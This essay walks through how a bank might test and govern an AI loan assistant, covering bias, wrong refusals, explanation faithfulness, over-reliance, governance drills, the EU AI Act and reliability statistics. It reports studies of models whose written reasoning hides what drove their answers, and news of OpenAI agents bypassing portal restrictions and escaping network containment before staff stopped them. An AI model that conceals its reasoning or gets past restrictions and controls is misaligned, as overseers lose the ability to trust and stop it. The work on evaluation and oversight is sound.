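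Berrayana, Rooney and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Bias Evaluation Methods Biased?* that widely used artificial tests rank the same models differently. Results also depend on the task. In *Bring Your Own Prompts* (2024), the similarity between paired answers was about 0.9 when models summarised conversations, but between 0.51 and 0.57 when they answered open-ended prompts that mentioned demographic groups. The loan assistant reads payslips and chats, so the bank needs a separate paired test for each task.

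Even a realistic paired test would miss the inequality between groups A and B. If the ranking model never receives names, changing a name can't affect its scores, yet its false positive rates for the two groups may still be 20% and 5%. The bank needs both kinds of test because a paired test checks whether a particular signal changes the scores, while a group comparison measures differences in outcomes.

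If the language model does respond to names, the best remedy is probably to remove them before it reads the file. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) reports a test in a Japanese setting in which models favoured women. Removing the name nearly eliminated the effect, but telling the models to ignore gender did not reduce it in any of the five tested. The file would still contain the applicant's address and way of writing.

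### Two errors in handling harmful requests

The loan assistant can produce harmful output, for example by insulting an applicant or explaining how to forge a payslip. It can also refuse harmless requests. "Could I be prosecuted if I entered the wrong income by mistake?" resembles a question about fraud, and "What happens to my loan if I die?" might trigger a filter for self-harm. An applicant who gets no answer to either question may make a worse decision about the loan.

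If a test counts only one of these errors, a system can score well by making more of the other. In the same way, an assistant that told everyone to phone the bank would score well on a test that counted only false repayment terms. Engineers who see only the harmful output that got through will tighten the filter after each failure, and their results won't show when it is blocking too much harmless output.

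OWASP's test for toxic output appears to have this weakness. In mastepanoski's summary, the tester tries to get harmful content through role-play, other languages and social engineering. The summary lists harmful content, bypassed filters and uneven moderation between languages as signs of failure, but not the refusal of a harmless question. The bank should add a set of harmless requests that look risky, and report both error rates.

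Nearly all requests in ordinary use are harmless, so even a small rate of wrong refusals affects many people. Suppose 20 of 10,000 messages are harmful, and the assistant refuses 95% of harmful messages and 2% of harmless ones. It refuses 19 harmful messages and lets one through, but it also refuses about 200 harmless ones, so more than nine in ten of its refusals are mistakes. Whether the bank should accept that is a value judgement, like any other choice of threshold, and depends on how bad the harmful message that gets through could be.

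What counts as harmful also depends on the setting. Telling an applicant "You probably won't get this loan" may be hurtful, but it may also spare them a futile application. Public benchmarks can't settle such cases for the bank, and they can badly misstate how often problems will occur. *Bring Your Own Prompts* reports a toxicity score of 0.351 for Gemini 2.5 Flash on a set of prompts from a widely used toxicity benchmark. On every other set of prompts in the study, the model's score was between ten and a thousand times lower.

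### Plausible and faithful explanations

An explanation is plausible if it convinces the reader, and faithful if it gives the factors that produced the result. Suppose the assistant tells an applicant that their application is low in the queue because of a short employment history. That explanation is plausible, but it is not faithful if the real reason is the applicant's neighbourhood.

The loan assistant's design makes this failure likely, because the language model that writes the explanations doesn't produce the ranking. Unless the bank's engineers give it details of the ranking model's calculation, its explanations will be guesses, usually plausible ones.

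A tester can check whether an explanation is faithful by changing the inputs. Suppose the stated reason for an application's low rank is a six-month employment history. If the tester extends the history to five years and the rank stays the same, the stated reason probably had little effect. If the tester then changes the neighbourhood and the rank changes, the explanation left out something important. The tester should also change factors together, since two problems may each be enough to keep an application at the bottom.

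Some language models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this text can leave out things that influenced the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. When a hint changed the model's answer, they checked whether the written reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1's did so 39% of the time.

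In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) tested models without hints by asking whether one thing was larger or older than another, and separately asking the reverse. If a model answers "yes" both times and gives a sensible argument for each answer, something other than the arguments must be producing the answers. Such contradictions appeared in 13% of question pairs for GPT-4o-mini, but only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning switched on.

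The results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet are compatible because the two studies counted different cases. Chen and colleagues counted only answers that a hint had changed, while Arcuschin and colleagues counted all pairs, including many where nothing was pushing the model towards a wrong answer. The bank is worried about hidden influences such as a name or a neighbourhood, so Chen and colleagues' figure of 25% is more relevant. All of these models date from early 2025 or earlier, and a model the bank rents now may do better or worse.

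Asking a model to explain its behaviour afterwards is also unreliable. Vohra and Ravikiran asked models about the purpose of requests that contained no demographic comparison. The models chose "a test of fairness or demographic bias" 74% of the time when it was one of the options, but described only 5% of the requests that way when they answered in their own words.

In mastepanoski's summary, the OWASP test for explainability covers faithfulness as well as plausibility. The tester requests explanations, compares them with the system's behaviour, checks for a record of each decision and judges whether a non-specialist could follow the wording. This can show that an explanation exists and matches the ranking in the cases tested, but not that applicants understand it. The bank could test understanding by giving former applicants an explanation based on an incorrect income and counting how many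 notice the error and know how to correct it.

### Over-reliance

The bank also wants to know whether loan officers approve the top of the queue without reading the files. According to mastepanoski, the OWASP test for over-reliance has the tester check the screen and the documentation for signs of uncertainty, warnings about the system's limits, prompts to check important outputs and a human review step. This is closer to an inspection than a test because it needs no users. It therefore can't show whether officers pay attention to the warnings.

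Explanations designed to help people check an answer can reduce over-reliance, as can first-person statements of uncertainty, according to a review of research on reliance (Microsoft, 2024). Microsoft also warns that such measures can backfire and increase over-reliance, so designers need to test them in context. In its design guidance, Microsoft describes evidence from user research as "indispensable".

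*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues) proposes an exercise that tests whether people recognise mistakes in a system's advice. The bank could run one with copies of closed applications, so that no real applicant waits longer. It would give officers 80 files, 40 of them with a deliberately wrong ranking, and ask which of the 80 deserve priority.

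Hunter and colleagues define over-reliance as trusting a system's advice when one would have decided better alone, so the bank needs a second group of officers who see the same files without the ranking. If the officers with the ranking judge 22 of the 40 misranked files correctly, and the officers without it judge 31 correctly, the ranking has made the first group worse at judging these files. The other 40 files, which are ranked correctly, would reveal officers who distrust the system even when it is right. Officers who know a drill is under way will probably read more carefully than usual, so the bank should tell them that drills happen but not when.

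## Showing that governance is in place

Suppose a reliance drill shows that loan officers judge files worse with the ranking than without it. Applicants benefit only if that finding reaches someone who is able and willing to withdraw the ranking. That depends on governance, and the bank has to look for evidence of it in the organisation because testing the loan assistant will not provide any.

### Whether governance belongs among the tests

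The main argument for treating governance as an enabling condition is that it belongs to the organisation, not the model. Two banks could run identical copies of the loan assistant, one with a manager who can block a release and one without. Apart from random variation, all 32 of OWASP's tests would give both banks the same results, because sending the assistant a chat message or payslip cannot reveal who has the power to block a release. The results would still be much more useful to the first bank, because only it has a manager who can block the release when a test fails.

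Scoring governance alongside the other properties could also wrongly suggest that a good result for one makes up for a bad result for another, for example that careful meeting minutes compensate for a data leak.

The argument against excluding governance is that people tend to assume that anything a scheme leaves out is already in place. A board that receives 32 test results and nothing on governance cannot tell whether anyone examined it. Neither the Testing Guide nor AISVS covers governance, so a bank that adopts only those two gets no reminder to check it. OWASP's *General controls*, a catalogue of security measures, says that a programme for governing AI is arguably outside the scope of cybersecurity. It includes one anyway, because such a programme gets an organisation to start taking control of AI security.

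The bank can accept both arguments by keeping governance out of its test scores but allowing no release until a named examiner has signed and dated a finding on governance.

### What an examiner looks at

The examiner first needs to know which AI systems the bank has. OWASP's minimum for AI governance starts with an inventory of current and planned uses, followed by a risk analysis that identifies who is responsible for each control. The inventory has to cover what staff actually use. For *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 senior practitioners. One worked at a government ministry where 94% of staff used generative AI every day while officials were still writing the policies, so a list of approved systems would have missed much of that use.

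The bank has already named an owner for each possible failure of the loan assistant. The examiner checks that these people still work there, know which failures they are responsible for, and have the staff to deal with them. If an owner can describe the last problem they handled, that is better evidence of governance than a chart with their name on it.

An examiner next needs to establish who can stop a release and who can overrule that person. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. At a company with this arrangement, an examiner would want to see what happened the last time leadership rejected a recommendation. At the bank, the loan product manager gains from an early launch, so somebody else should have the power to stop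 one.

Decision records should give the system version, the test results the decision-maker saw, the reasons and any objections. The examiner checks the dates, since someone may have written the reasons after the launch. A register with 50 approvals and no refusals or conditions deserves a closer look, although the systems may all have been good. OWASP recommends tracking versions of the code, configuration, training data and model together. If the bank tracks only the model, an engineer could change the assistant's instructions and the old approval would still seem to apply.

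For each past incident, the examiner needs to know when it happened, when staff noticed it, when they acted and when they told the people affected. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), an OpenAI agent bypassed restrictions on an Australian Medicare statistics portal in June 2026, and the authorities learned of it only in September. That delay would call for better monitoring if OpenAI took months to notice the incident, or better incident reporting if staff had known since June.

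Finally, the examiner reads the supplier contracts. For the rented language model, the bank needs notice before the vendor changes the model, time to retest, prompt warning of security incidents and a way to leave the vendor. It also needs a current employee to read the notices, because 30 days' warning does little good if it goes to the mailbox of someone who has left the bank.

### ISO/IEC 42001

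ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is a management-system standard for AI. It sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI work, as ISO/IEC 27001 does for information security and ISO 9001 does for quality. To meet the standard, an organisation must decide which activities its management system covers, adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities, and assess risks and effects on people. It must then choose controls, audit its own work and correct any problems it finds. An annex lists possible controls, and the organisation must justify any it leaves out.

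An outside certification body can audit the organisation and issue a certificate, which normally lasts three years with yearly checks. The certificate means that the auditors examined a sample of evidence and found that, at the time of the audit, the management system met the standard for the activities the certificate covers. They may have read the bank's test reports, but they did not have to test the loan assistant themselves.

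The standard also does not set pass marks. An auditor can confirm that the bank chose a limit on the rate of false repayment terms, measured that rate and acted on the result. If the bank chose a limit of 10%, it might still get its certificate even though one applicant in ten could be reading false terms.

OWASP considers ISO/IEC 42001 sufficient for a governance programme but points out that it does not explain how engineers build and maintain AI, including how to train a model, trace data, manage versions and validate a system continuously. For these, OWASP recommends ISO/IEC 5338, which covers the life cycle of an AI system.

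If the vendor of the language model presents a certificate, the bank should first read its scope, because the certificate may cover a different part of the vendor's business. The bank should also ask which controls the vendor left out and what problems the auditors found. Even good answers would only describe the vendor's management, so the bank would still have to test the model in its own loan assistant.

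### Scoring maturity

A maturity model grades how developed an organisation's practices are. Meucci, who leads the OWASP AI Maturity Assessment, explains that the project took an older model for software security as its foundation. Its eight areas are:

- responsible AI
- governance
- data management
- privacy
- design
- implementation
- verification
- operations

The assessment therefore covers more than governance in the narrow sense. Under verification, for example, an organisation considers how thoroughly it tests its AI systems.

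Staff answer simple questions about each area and score the answers 0 for no maturity, 0.33 for initial, 0.66 for partial or 1 for full maturity. These scores are ranks, so equal increases don't necessarily represent equal progress. Appointing the first person to handle incidents might raise a score from 0 to 0.33, and tidying up the paperwork might raise it from 0.66 to 1, which is almost the same increase. Averages can also hide a serious gap. A bank with full marks in seven areas and 0 in operations would average 0.875, even though nobody was monitoring its systems in service.

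The greater weakness is that organisations can score themselves. Managers may exaggerate, especially if they expect customers to see the result. Honest staff can also be wrong, for instance if they believe the bank has an incident procedure because they once saw a draft. Meucci's advice on choosing an AI supplier partly accounts for this by rating a supplier's internal assessment report as "bad" evidence of maturity and a certificate of achievement from an OWASP assessment as "good". But the certificate deserves more weight than the report only if someone independent checked the supplier's answers.

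The bank can make its own scores more reliable by requiring a document or demonstration for each answer above 0. Internal auditors could then rescore a random sample without seeing the original scores. If they often give 0.33 where the managers gave 1, the bank should not rely on the remaining scores. Self-assessment works best when the bank uses it privately to find weaknesses, because staff then have less reason to hide them.

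Bosch and colleagues reject a single maturity scale for all organisations. Two of them had earlier proposed a five-level maturity model, but after the interviews they concluded that such a model hides more than it shows. They now rate an organisation on eight dimensions, including governance, human oversight and how much authority the AI has, and higher levels are not automatically better. They propose that trustworthiness depends on whether the controls fit the AI's authority. An assistant that only ranks loan applications may need simpler controls than one that approves loans. If a bank let its ranking assistant approve loans and changed nothing else, the bank's maturity scores could stay the same while its governance became inadequate.

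### Whether certificates and scores predict fewer failures

A customer who asks for a certificate or a maturity score presumably hopes that suppliers with good ones have fewer failures. Meucci recommends the OWASP assessment but doesn't give failure rates for organisations with high and low scores. Bosch and colleagues present their idea about matching controls to authority as a hypothesis for others to test, which their 18 interviews could not have settled. The bank therefore has no reason from either source to expect fewer failures from a supplier with a better score.

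A simple comparison of certified and uncertified companies would be hard to interpret. Careful companies may be more likely to seek certification, and they might have had fewer failures without it. Companies with good monitoring also notice and record more incidents, so better governance could raise the count. A fair study would follow similar companies before and after certification and count failures without relying on the companies' own reports. Unless a supplier can point to such a study, the bank should treat a certificate as evidence of how the supplier manages its work, and look elsewhere for evidence of how often its systems fail.

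### Drills and tracing

We can test parts of governance directly by treating the organisation as the system being tested. The input might be an alarm or a failed test result, and the output is what people do about it.

In a stop drill, an internal auditor tells the duty manager on a Saturday evening that the chat has revealed another applicant's income. The criterion might be that the chat is offline within 60 minutes. To protect real applicants, the bank can run the drill on a copy of the system, as long as staff have to use the same switch and permissions. The auditor records when someone read the message, when someone decided to stop the chat and when it stopped, so that the bank can see which step caused any delay. For example, a faster switch would hardly help if the manager spent 50 minutes looking for someone with the right password.

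A release drill checks whether a failed test stops a release. The auditor adds a harmless fault to a version that is due for release and confirms that the test detects it. The drill succeeds if the owner blocks the version, and fails if the version reaches the last step before customers, where the auditor must be ready to remove it.

In tracing, the auditor takes a random sample of changes from the server logs and follows each one back to an approval and the test results behind it. A sample drawn from the approvals would miss any change that nobody approved. Even if all 30 changes in a sample have a valid approval, nearly a tenth of all changes could still lack one. A bank that made only 40 changes in a year can check them all. The auditor should also trace forwards, from each failed test to the repair and the retest.

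The bank can test its vendor's promises in a similar way, by asking the vendor to send a practice security warning and timing how long the warning takes to reach the head of security.

Drills show more about whether people can act than about whether they would be willing to. A duty manager risks nothing by taking a copy of the chat offline in a drill, but could lose a promotion by cancelling a launch that the chief executive has already announced.

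### Stopping within 35 seconds

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes the company's safeguards, which include a central system for tracking and stopping the models that its researchers run. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, this system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause a job. Model output also stops if the system itself goes down.

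The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 explains in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) that the stop acts on the infrastructure that runs the models, so it works whether or not a researcher has built a stop function into a particular program. The stop is delayed because the infrastructure briefly stores each job's permission to run before checking it again.

A tester could check the 35-second figure by ordering stops at random times and on different kinds of job. The tester could also switch off the central system to see whether the models stop.

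The 35 seconds start only once someone has decided to stop the job, and an incident two months earlier lasted far longer. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) describes an agent in training that reached an outside chatbot on 20 September through a gap in the network filtering. An alert went off about 12 minutes after the agent's first successful query, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic stop that OpenAI expected did not happen, and staff ended the run by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

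OpenAI already had a rule for serious alerts. According to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published that August, when monitoring finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Assuming the September alert was of this kind, staff took about five times as long as the rule allowed. If they spent most of that time deciding what to do, a 35-second stop would have made very little difference.

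One response is to replace a manager's decision with an automatic stop. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI's monitoring now stops a job automatically if it detects that a model has reached the internet. An automatic stop is far easier to test than a manager's judgement, and the September failure is a good reason to test the stop often. However, it works only for events that somebody defined in advance.

Everything else depends on someone being willing to give the order, which a timed test can't measure. In its framework, OpenAI promises to "halt further development" of a model that reaches the highest risk level until the company has specified adequate safeguards. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026) notes that the promise is voluntary. The experts Fortune interviewed thought OpenAI might already have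 crossed the line.

Past decisions made under pressure are better evidence of willingness than promises or drills. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had paused some training for two weeks and was holding back its largest planned training run of that type. After the September incident, it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October. These pauses were expensive, so they are evidence that the company will sometimes stop. Both followed incidents, although in August OpenAI also cited preliminary evidence that an upcoming model might reach the highest risk level for cybersecurity. The pauses are therefore weaker evidence of what OpenAI would do if a warning came before any incident and a competitor was about to release a similar model.

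According to Stan, California's governor ordered state officials in September to advance a "kill switch" for the most capable models and to check regularly that it works. Those checks would cover the mechanism, but the state would still need to know who had the authority to use it and what might discourage them from doing so.

The bank can depend less on one person's courage by having the chat shut down by default after a serious privacy alert. The chat would go offline after 60 minutes unless the data protection officer recorded a reason to keep it running. An auditor could test whether it does go offline when nobody responds.

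### Duties under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires both measurements and evidence of governance for high-risk systems. If the bank lends to people in the EU, its ranking model is probably high-risk, because Annex III includes systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness. The bank trained the model and uses it, so it would have duties as both a provider and a deployer. The table covers the main duties of providers.

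| Article | Duty | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Manage risks throughout the system's life, and test against metrics and thresholds set beforehand | Process and measurement |
| 10 | Manage training and test data, and check them for errors, gaps and bias | Process and measurement |
| 11 and 12 | Write technical documentation, and build the system so that it logs events automatically | Records |
| 13 | Give deployers instructions that include the system's accuracy and limits | Records containing measurements |
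| 14 | Design the system so that people can oversee, override and stop it | Design and process |
| 15 | Achieve appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Measurement |
| 17 | Run a quality management system | Process and records |
| 72 | Collect and analyse data on performance in service | Process and measurement |
| 73 | Report serious incidents to the authorities | Process and records |

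Article 15 depends most directly on measured performance, but it gives no figure for "appropriate" accuracy, so the bank has to choose a threshold and defend it. Article 14 is mostly about design, and an inspector can check that a stop button exists. A drill would show whether staff can find the button and are allowed to press it. For Article 73, an auditor can trace each serious incident from the bank's log to the report the bank sent to the authorities, and compare the dates with the legal deadline.

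These duties do not apply yet. In *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, Mills (2026) reports that a new regulation moved the date for Annex III systems back by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. High-risk AI in products already covered by EU safety law has until August 2028. The obligations on risk management, data governance and human oversight did not change. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo considers the changes largely cosmetic and argues that the EU has mainly gained time. The duty to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system was not postponed and has applied since 2 August 2026, so the loan assistant's chat window already has to meet it.

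An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate could help the bank organise its evidence for process duties, but it would not supply the measurements. OWASP describes the Act as more concerned with outcomes than control-based standards such as ISO/IEC 27001 are, and advises organisations to add ways to show that they have reduced risks enough. It also warns against treating the Act as a complete list of risks. The Act aims to prevent harm to people and society, not to protect company secrets, so a bank that planned its controls from the Act alone could overlook what it would lose if someone stole its ranking model.

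## Measuring reliability and where measurement stops

The bank treats reliability as an enabling condition, meaning that other results depend on it. But it also listed misquoted interest rates under reliability and tested for them, with a pass mark of 1%. The two roles, condition and test target, suit different parts of reliability.

### Condition or target

Reliability is arguably a condition for testing other properties, because a system's output can vary between runs. If the language model extracts slightly different figures from the same payslips each time, the ranking changes, and a bias result from one ranking is weak evidence about the next. A security tester has the same difficulty with an attack that works only on some runs.

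Testers can overcome this kind of variation by repeating the test. If the gap in average rank between two districts varies from run to run with a standard deviation of ten places, the average of 100 independent runs has a standard error of one place, because the error shrinks with the square root of the number of runs. A system can behave randomly and still have stable probabilities, which a tester can measure with enough runs.

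Extra runs do not help if the probabilities change between the test and actual use. If the vendor replaces the language model the night after the test, 100 runs on the old model are not much better than one. The same is true if the bank tests with different settings from those its customers get, or if applicants' questions change over time. Repeated runs therefore measure reliability only if the system in use, and the way people use it, match what the bank tested. Testing the assistant before launch cannot establish this, so someone has to compare version numbers, settings and logs.

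Most other parts of reliability can be tested. OWASP tests for hallucinations and for robustness to new data, and NIST expects organisations to measure reliability. The *Starter Kit for Testing LLM Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* from IMDA, Singapore's media and communications regulator, includes a section on consistency of results.

*Beyond Benchmark Islands* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures five properties of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with software tools. Two of the five are reliability and robustness. In this paper, an agent counts as unreliable if it gets a task wrong or wrongly refuses a legitimate request. If a bank treated reliability only as a condition, and not as a property to measure, it might have nobody checking the interest rates.

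### Five measures

Reliability has several aspects, and a system can do well on one and badly on another.

| Aspect | Measure |
|---|---|
| Average accuracy | Correct answers as a share of all answers |
| Consistency across runs | Share of questions that the system answers correctly on every one of *k* runs |
| Robustness to rewording | Share of questions that the system answers correctly in every wording tried |
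| Calibration | Average gap between the predicted probability and the observed rate |
| Time to failure | Operating time divided by the number of failures |

Two assistants with the same average accuracy can differ greatly in consistency. Suppose each answers 90% of the bank's 100 test questions correctly on average. The steady assistant always gets the same 90 right. The erratic assistant has a 90% chance of getting any given question right each time.

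Researchers write pass@1 for accuracy on a single try, pass@*k* for the chance of at least one success in *k* tries, and pass<sup>*k*</sup> for the chance of succeeding on all *k*. If the chance of a right answer to a question is *p* and the tries are independent, then

pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>

pass<sup>*k*</sup> = *p*<sup>*k*</sup>

Testers average both measures over all the questions. With four tries, the steady assistant scores 90% on each. The erratic one scores 99.99% on pass@4 but only 66% on pass<sup>4</sup>.

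The two assistants also need different remedies. The bank can find the ten questions that the steady assistant gets wrong and send them to a loan officer. The erratic assistant has no fixed set of questions it gets wrong, but the bank could ask it each question three times and use the majority answer, which would raise accuracy to about 97%. Voting would not help the steady assistant. Consistency is also not enough without accuracy, since an assistant that quoted last year's rate every time would be perfectly consistent but wrong.

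To test robustness to rewording, the tester asks for the same fact in several ways, such as "Can I pay it off early?" and "What does it cost to clear the loan next year?" Each version must have the same correct answer. As in a paired test, the tester also repeats some questions unchanged to get a baseline.

Calibration applies to predictions that come with a probability. Suppose the ranking model gives 1,000 applicants a 10% chance of default and 500 applicants a 30% chance. If 13% of the first 1,000 and 36% of the other 500 default, the gaps are three and six percentage points. Weighted by the number of applicants, the average gap is four points:

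(1,000 × 3 + 500 × 6) / 1,500 = 4

A model with a small calibration gap may still not be useful. If 20% of applicants default, a model that assigns every applicant a 20% chance of default is perfectly calibrated but cannot rank them by risk.

Time to failure suits systems that run continuously. If failures arrive at a constant rate and the mean time to failure is *m* hours, the chance of running for *t* hours without a failure is *e*<sup>−*t*/*m*</sup>. With a mean of 1,000 hours, the chance of running for 1,000 hours without a failure is only 37%. The bank may prefer to count conversations between failures, because few applicants use the chat overnight. It should also check whether the failure rate is constant, since false terms may come in bursts after a change in interest rates.

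### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured consistency and robustness to rewording together, using 544 questions that most people find easy. One question shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word. The questions come in 136 families of four. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each family has one original question and three variations that change the wording, the objects or the layout.

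Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models. The five best answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. On a stricter score, which required a model to answer all four questions in a family correctly on repeated attempts, the same five averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. They scored 100% when success on any of several attempts was enough, so they could do the tasks but did not do them every time.

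The errors were concentrated in about 14% of the families, where roughly one answer in five was wrong. To pass a family, a model must answer each of four questions correctly on all four attempts, for a total of 16 correct answers. If a model were right 97% of the time and its errors were independent, it would pass only 0.97<sup>16</sup>, or about 61%, of families. The actual average was much higher because the errors were clustered. This suggests that the best models are closer to the steady assistant than to the erratic one, and that a bank that finds the weak spots can plan around them.

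Cheaper models may be much less consistent. Kelly and colleagues singled out 12 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, and the lowest score among them on the stricter measure was 18.6%. A vendor that moves the loan assistant to a faster, cheaper model without notice could therefore greatly reduce its consistency.

The choice of questions makes the models look worse than they would on a random sample of easy questions. Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five earlier models had got it wrong at least once in four attempts. They also looked for failures that people would find absurd. The bank therefore cannot conclude that one in seven of its own simple questions will cause failures. The result does show that a model can have high single-try accuracy and still fail repeatedly on easy tasks.

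Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped much less on images than on text. Rojas (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that the two most common faults were misjudging a position, direction or path (31%) and miscounting objects (23%). The loan assistant's most similar task is reading photographed payslips, where putting a figure in the wrong column could change an applicant's recorded income. The bank should test this task separately from the chat.

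### Errors over many steps

The exam covers single questions, but small error rates matter more when a system has to complete a chain of steps. Suppose the bank extends the assistant so that it prepares an application in ten steps, from reading the payslip to calculating the monthly payment. If each step has a 96% chance of being right, one mistake spoils the result and the steps are independent, the chance of a correct application is

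0.96<sup>10</sup> ≈ 66%

To get 99% of applications right, the assistant would need to get each step right about 99.9% of the time. Rojas points out that a model with single-try accuracy of 96% to 98% can fail most multi-step tasks. If the steps are independent, a model with 96% accuracy fails more than half of tasks with 17 or more steps, and a model with 98% accuracy fails more than half of those with 35 or more.

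Steps are often dependent, though. Suppose 4% of payslips are so blurred that the assistant gets all ten steps wrong, and it handles the others perfectly. Each step still has an accuracy of 96%, but now 96% of applications are right. If instead no two errors fell on the same application, ten steps with 4% errors each would make 40% of applications wrong, leaving 60% right. With per-step accuracy of 96%, the share of applications that are right can therefore be anywhere from 60% to 96%.

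A tester can calculate the chance that every step is right exactly, without assuming the steps are independent, by multiplying the chance that the first step is right by the chance that the second is right when the first was, and so on. But the tester has to measure these chances during complete runs, because a test that gives the assistant a tidy input for step eight will miss errors caused by the notes and documents the assistant accumulates in steps one to seven.

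If a check after each step corrects half the errors without introducing new ones, accuracy per step rises from 96% to 98%, and the share of correct ten-step applications rises from 66% to 82%, again assuming independence. The bank cares about finished applications, so it should test complete ones and use the step-by-step results to find where they go wrong.

### Failures too rare to test

Suppose the bank wants to show with 95% confidence that fewer than one conversation in a million contains a false repayment term. By the 3/*n* rule, it needs about three million representative conversations with no failures. The table shows how long that would take at 50,000 conversations a year.

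| Failure rate to rule out | Clean conversations needed | Time at 50,000 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 2 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 3 weeks |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 7 months |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 60 years |

A computer can simulate three million conversations quickly, and at one cent each they would cost $30,000, which a bank could afford. Checking them is harder, because loan officers who spent five minutes on each would need 250,000 hours. A model judge could do the first reading. If it wrongly flagged one good conversation in 1,000, officers would have only about 3,000 flagged conversations to review, but the bank would still need to know how many false terms the judge had missed.

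The simulated conversations must also resemble real ones, including the strange ones. A failure that happens once in a million conversations may require an unusual combination of circumstances, such as a joint loan, a recent change of name and a payment holiday. If nobody included that combination in the simulator, running it longer will not produce the failure. Qi and colleagues similarly argue that benchmark scores are least dependable for rare events with serious consequences.

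Testers who deliberately include more of the dangerous cases can calculate a failure rate from the results only if they know how often each kind of case occurs in real use. Qi and colleagues therefore distinguish an estimate of average performance from a score that gives extra weight to high-risk scenarios. After they improved the instructions and safeguards of 13 systems, two of the systems achieved perfect risk-weighted scores on 100 scenarios. Even if those scenarios had been a random sample of real use, a system that passed all 100 could still fail about 3% of the time.

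Safety engineers faced this problem long before language models. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA considered software on which lives depend, such as aircraft controls. Such software may need a failure rate as low as one failure per billion hours. Supporting that rate with 95% confidence would take about three billion hours of testing without a failure, or some 340,000 years. Testing 1,000 copies at once would still take 340 years.

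Butler and Finelli also looked at ways to avoid so much testing. One was to fit a curve to the failure rate as it falls with each bug fix, then extrapolate. They found that this still required an impractical amount of testing. Another was to run several separately written programs and combine their outputs by voting. The reliability calculation for this method usually depends on the programs failing independently, and confirming this at such low failure rates would itself take an impractical amount of testing.

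Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by asking what an observer should believe after a long run without failures. Suppose the observer starts with no idea of the failure rate and treats every possible rate as equally plausible. After *t*<sub>0</sub> hours without a failure, the chance of another *t* hours without one is

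*t*<sub>0</sub> / (*t*<sub>0</sub> + *t*)

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has only a 50% chance of running for another 1,000 without failing. The same formula works approximately for conversations. After 50,000 conversations without a failure, the loan assistant would have about a 5% chance of completing the next million without one.

An observer who already had strong reasons to expect a very low failure rate could be more confident. But to support a claim of one failure in a billion hours, those reasons would have to be extremely strong, and Littlewood and Strigini doubted that good development methods, past experience with similar products or mathematical proof could provide them. A proof can contain mistakes, or it can show that a system meets the wrong requirement.

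Both papers are about conventional software, but the arithmetic depends only on counting failures, so it applies equally to a language model. In practice, the bank is in a worse position than an aircraft manufacturer, because its engineers cannot read the language model's rules and have less evidence besides the tests.

### What safety engineers do instead

When engineers cannot show that a component is reliable enough, they try to design the system to depend less on it. One method is redundancy. The bank could add a separate program that checks every figure in the chat against the current loan table and blocks any mismatch. If the assistant states a false figure in one conversation in 1,000 and the checker misses one false figure in 1,000, a false figure would get through in about one conversation in a million, provided the two fail independently. The bank could test each rate with about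 3,000 failure-free trials, using conversations for the assistant and planted false figures for the checker.

This argument depends mostly on the checker's errors being independent of the assistant's. Suppose one in 100 of the assistant's errors comes from an outdated loan table that the checker also uses. The checker will pass all of these, so at least one conversation in 100,000 will contain a false figure, ten times the target. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, John Knight and Nancy Leveson (1986) tested 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs. Several versions failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Two language models trained on similar text may share even more weaknesses, so a conventional program is a better checker here than a second model.

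Another method is to restrict what the system does. If the bank offers 30 loans with six terms each, there are only 180 values to get right. Software could copy these from the table into fixed wording, and staff could check them all. The bank would then not need to sample those values, although it would still have to test whether the assistant picks the right loan. Restricting the assistant makes it less useful, because some applicants will ask questions that the fixed wording does not answer.

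Engineers also collect field data, which are records of how a system performs in service. The bank might open the chat to 5% of applicants, watch for errors and admit more people as evidence accumulates. This limits the harm while the failure rate is still uncertain. Real applicants also ask strange questions that were missing from the simulator, though never enough of them to rule out very rare failures quickly.

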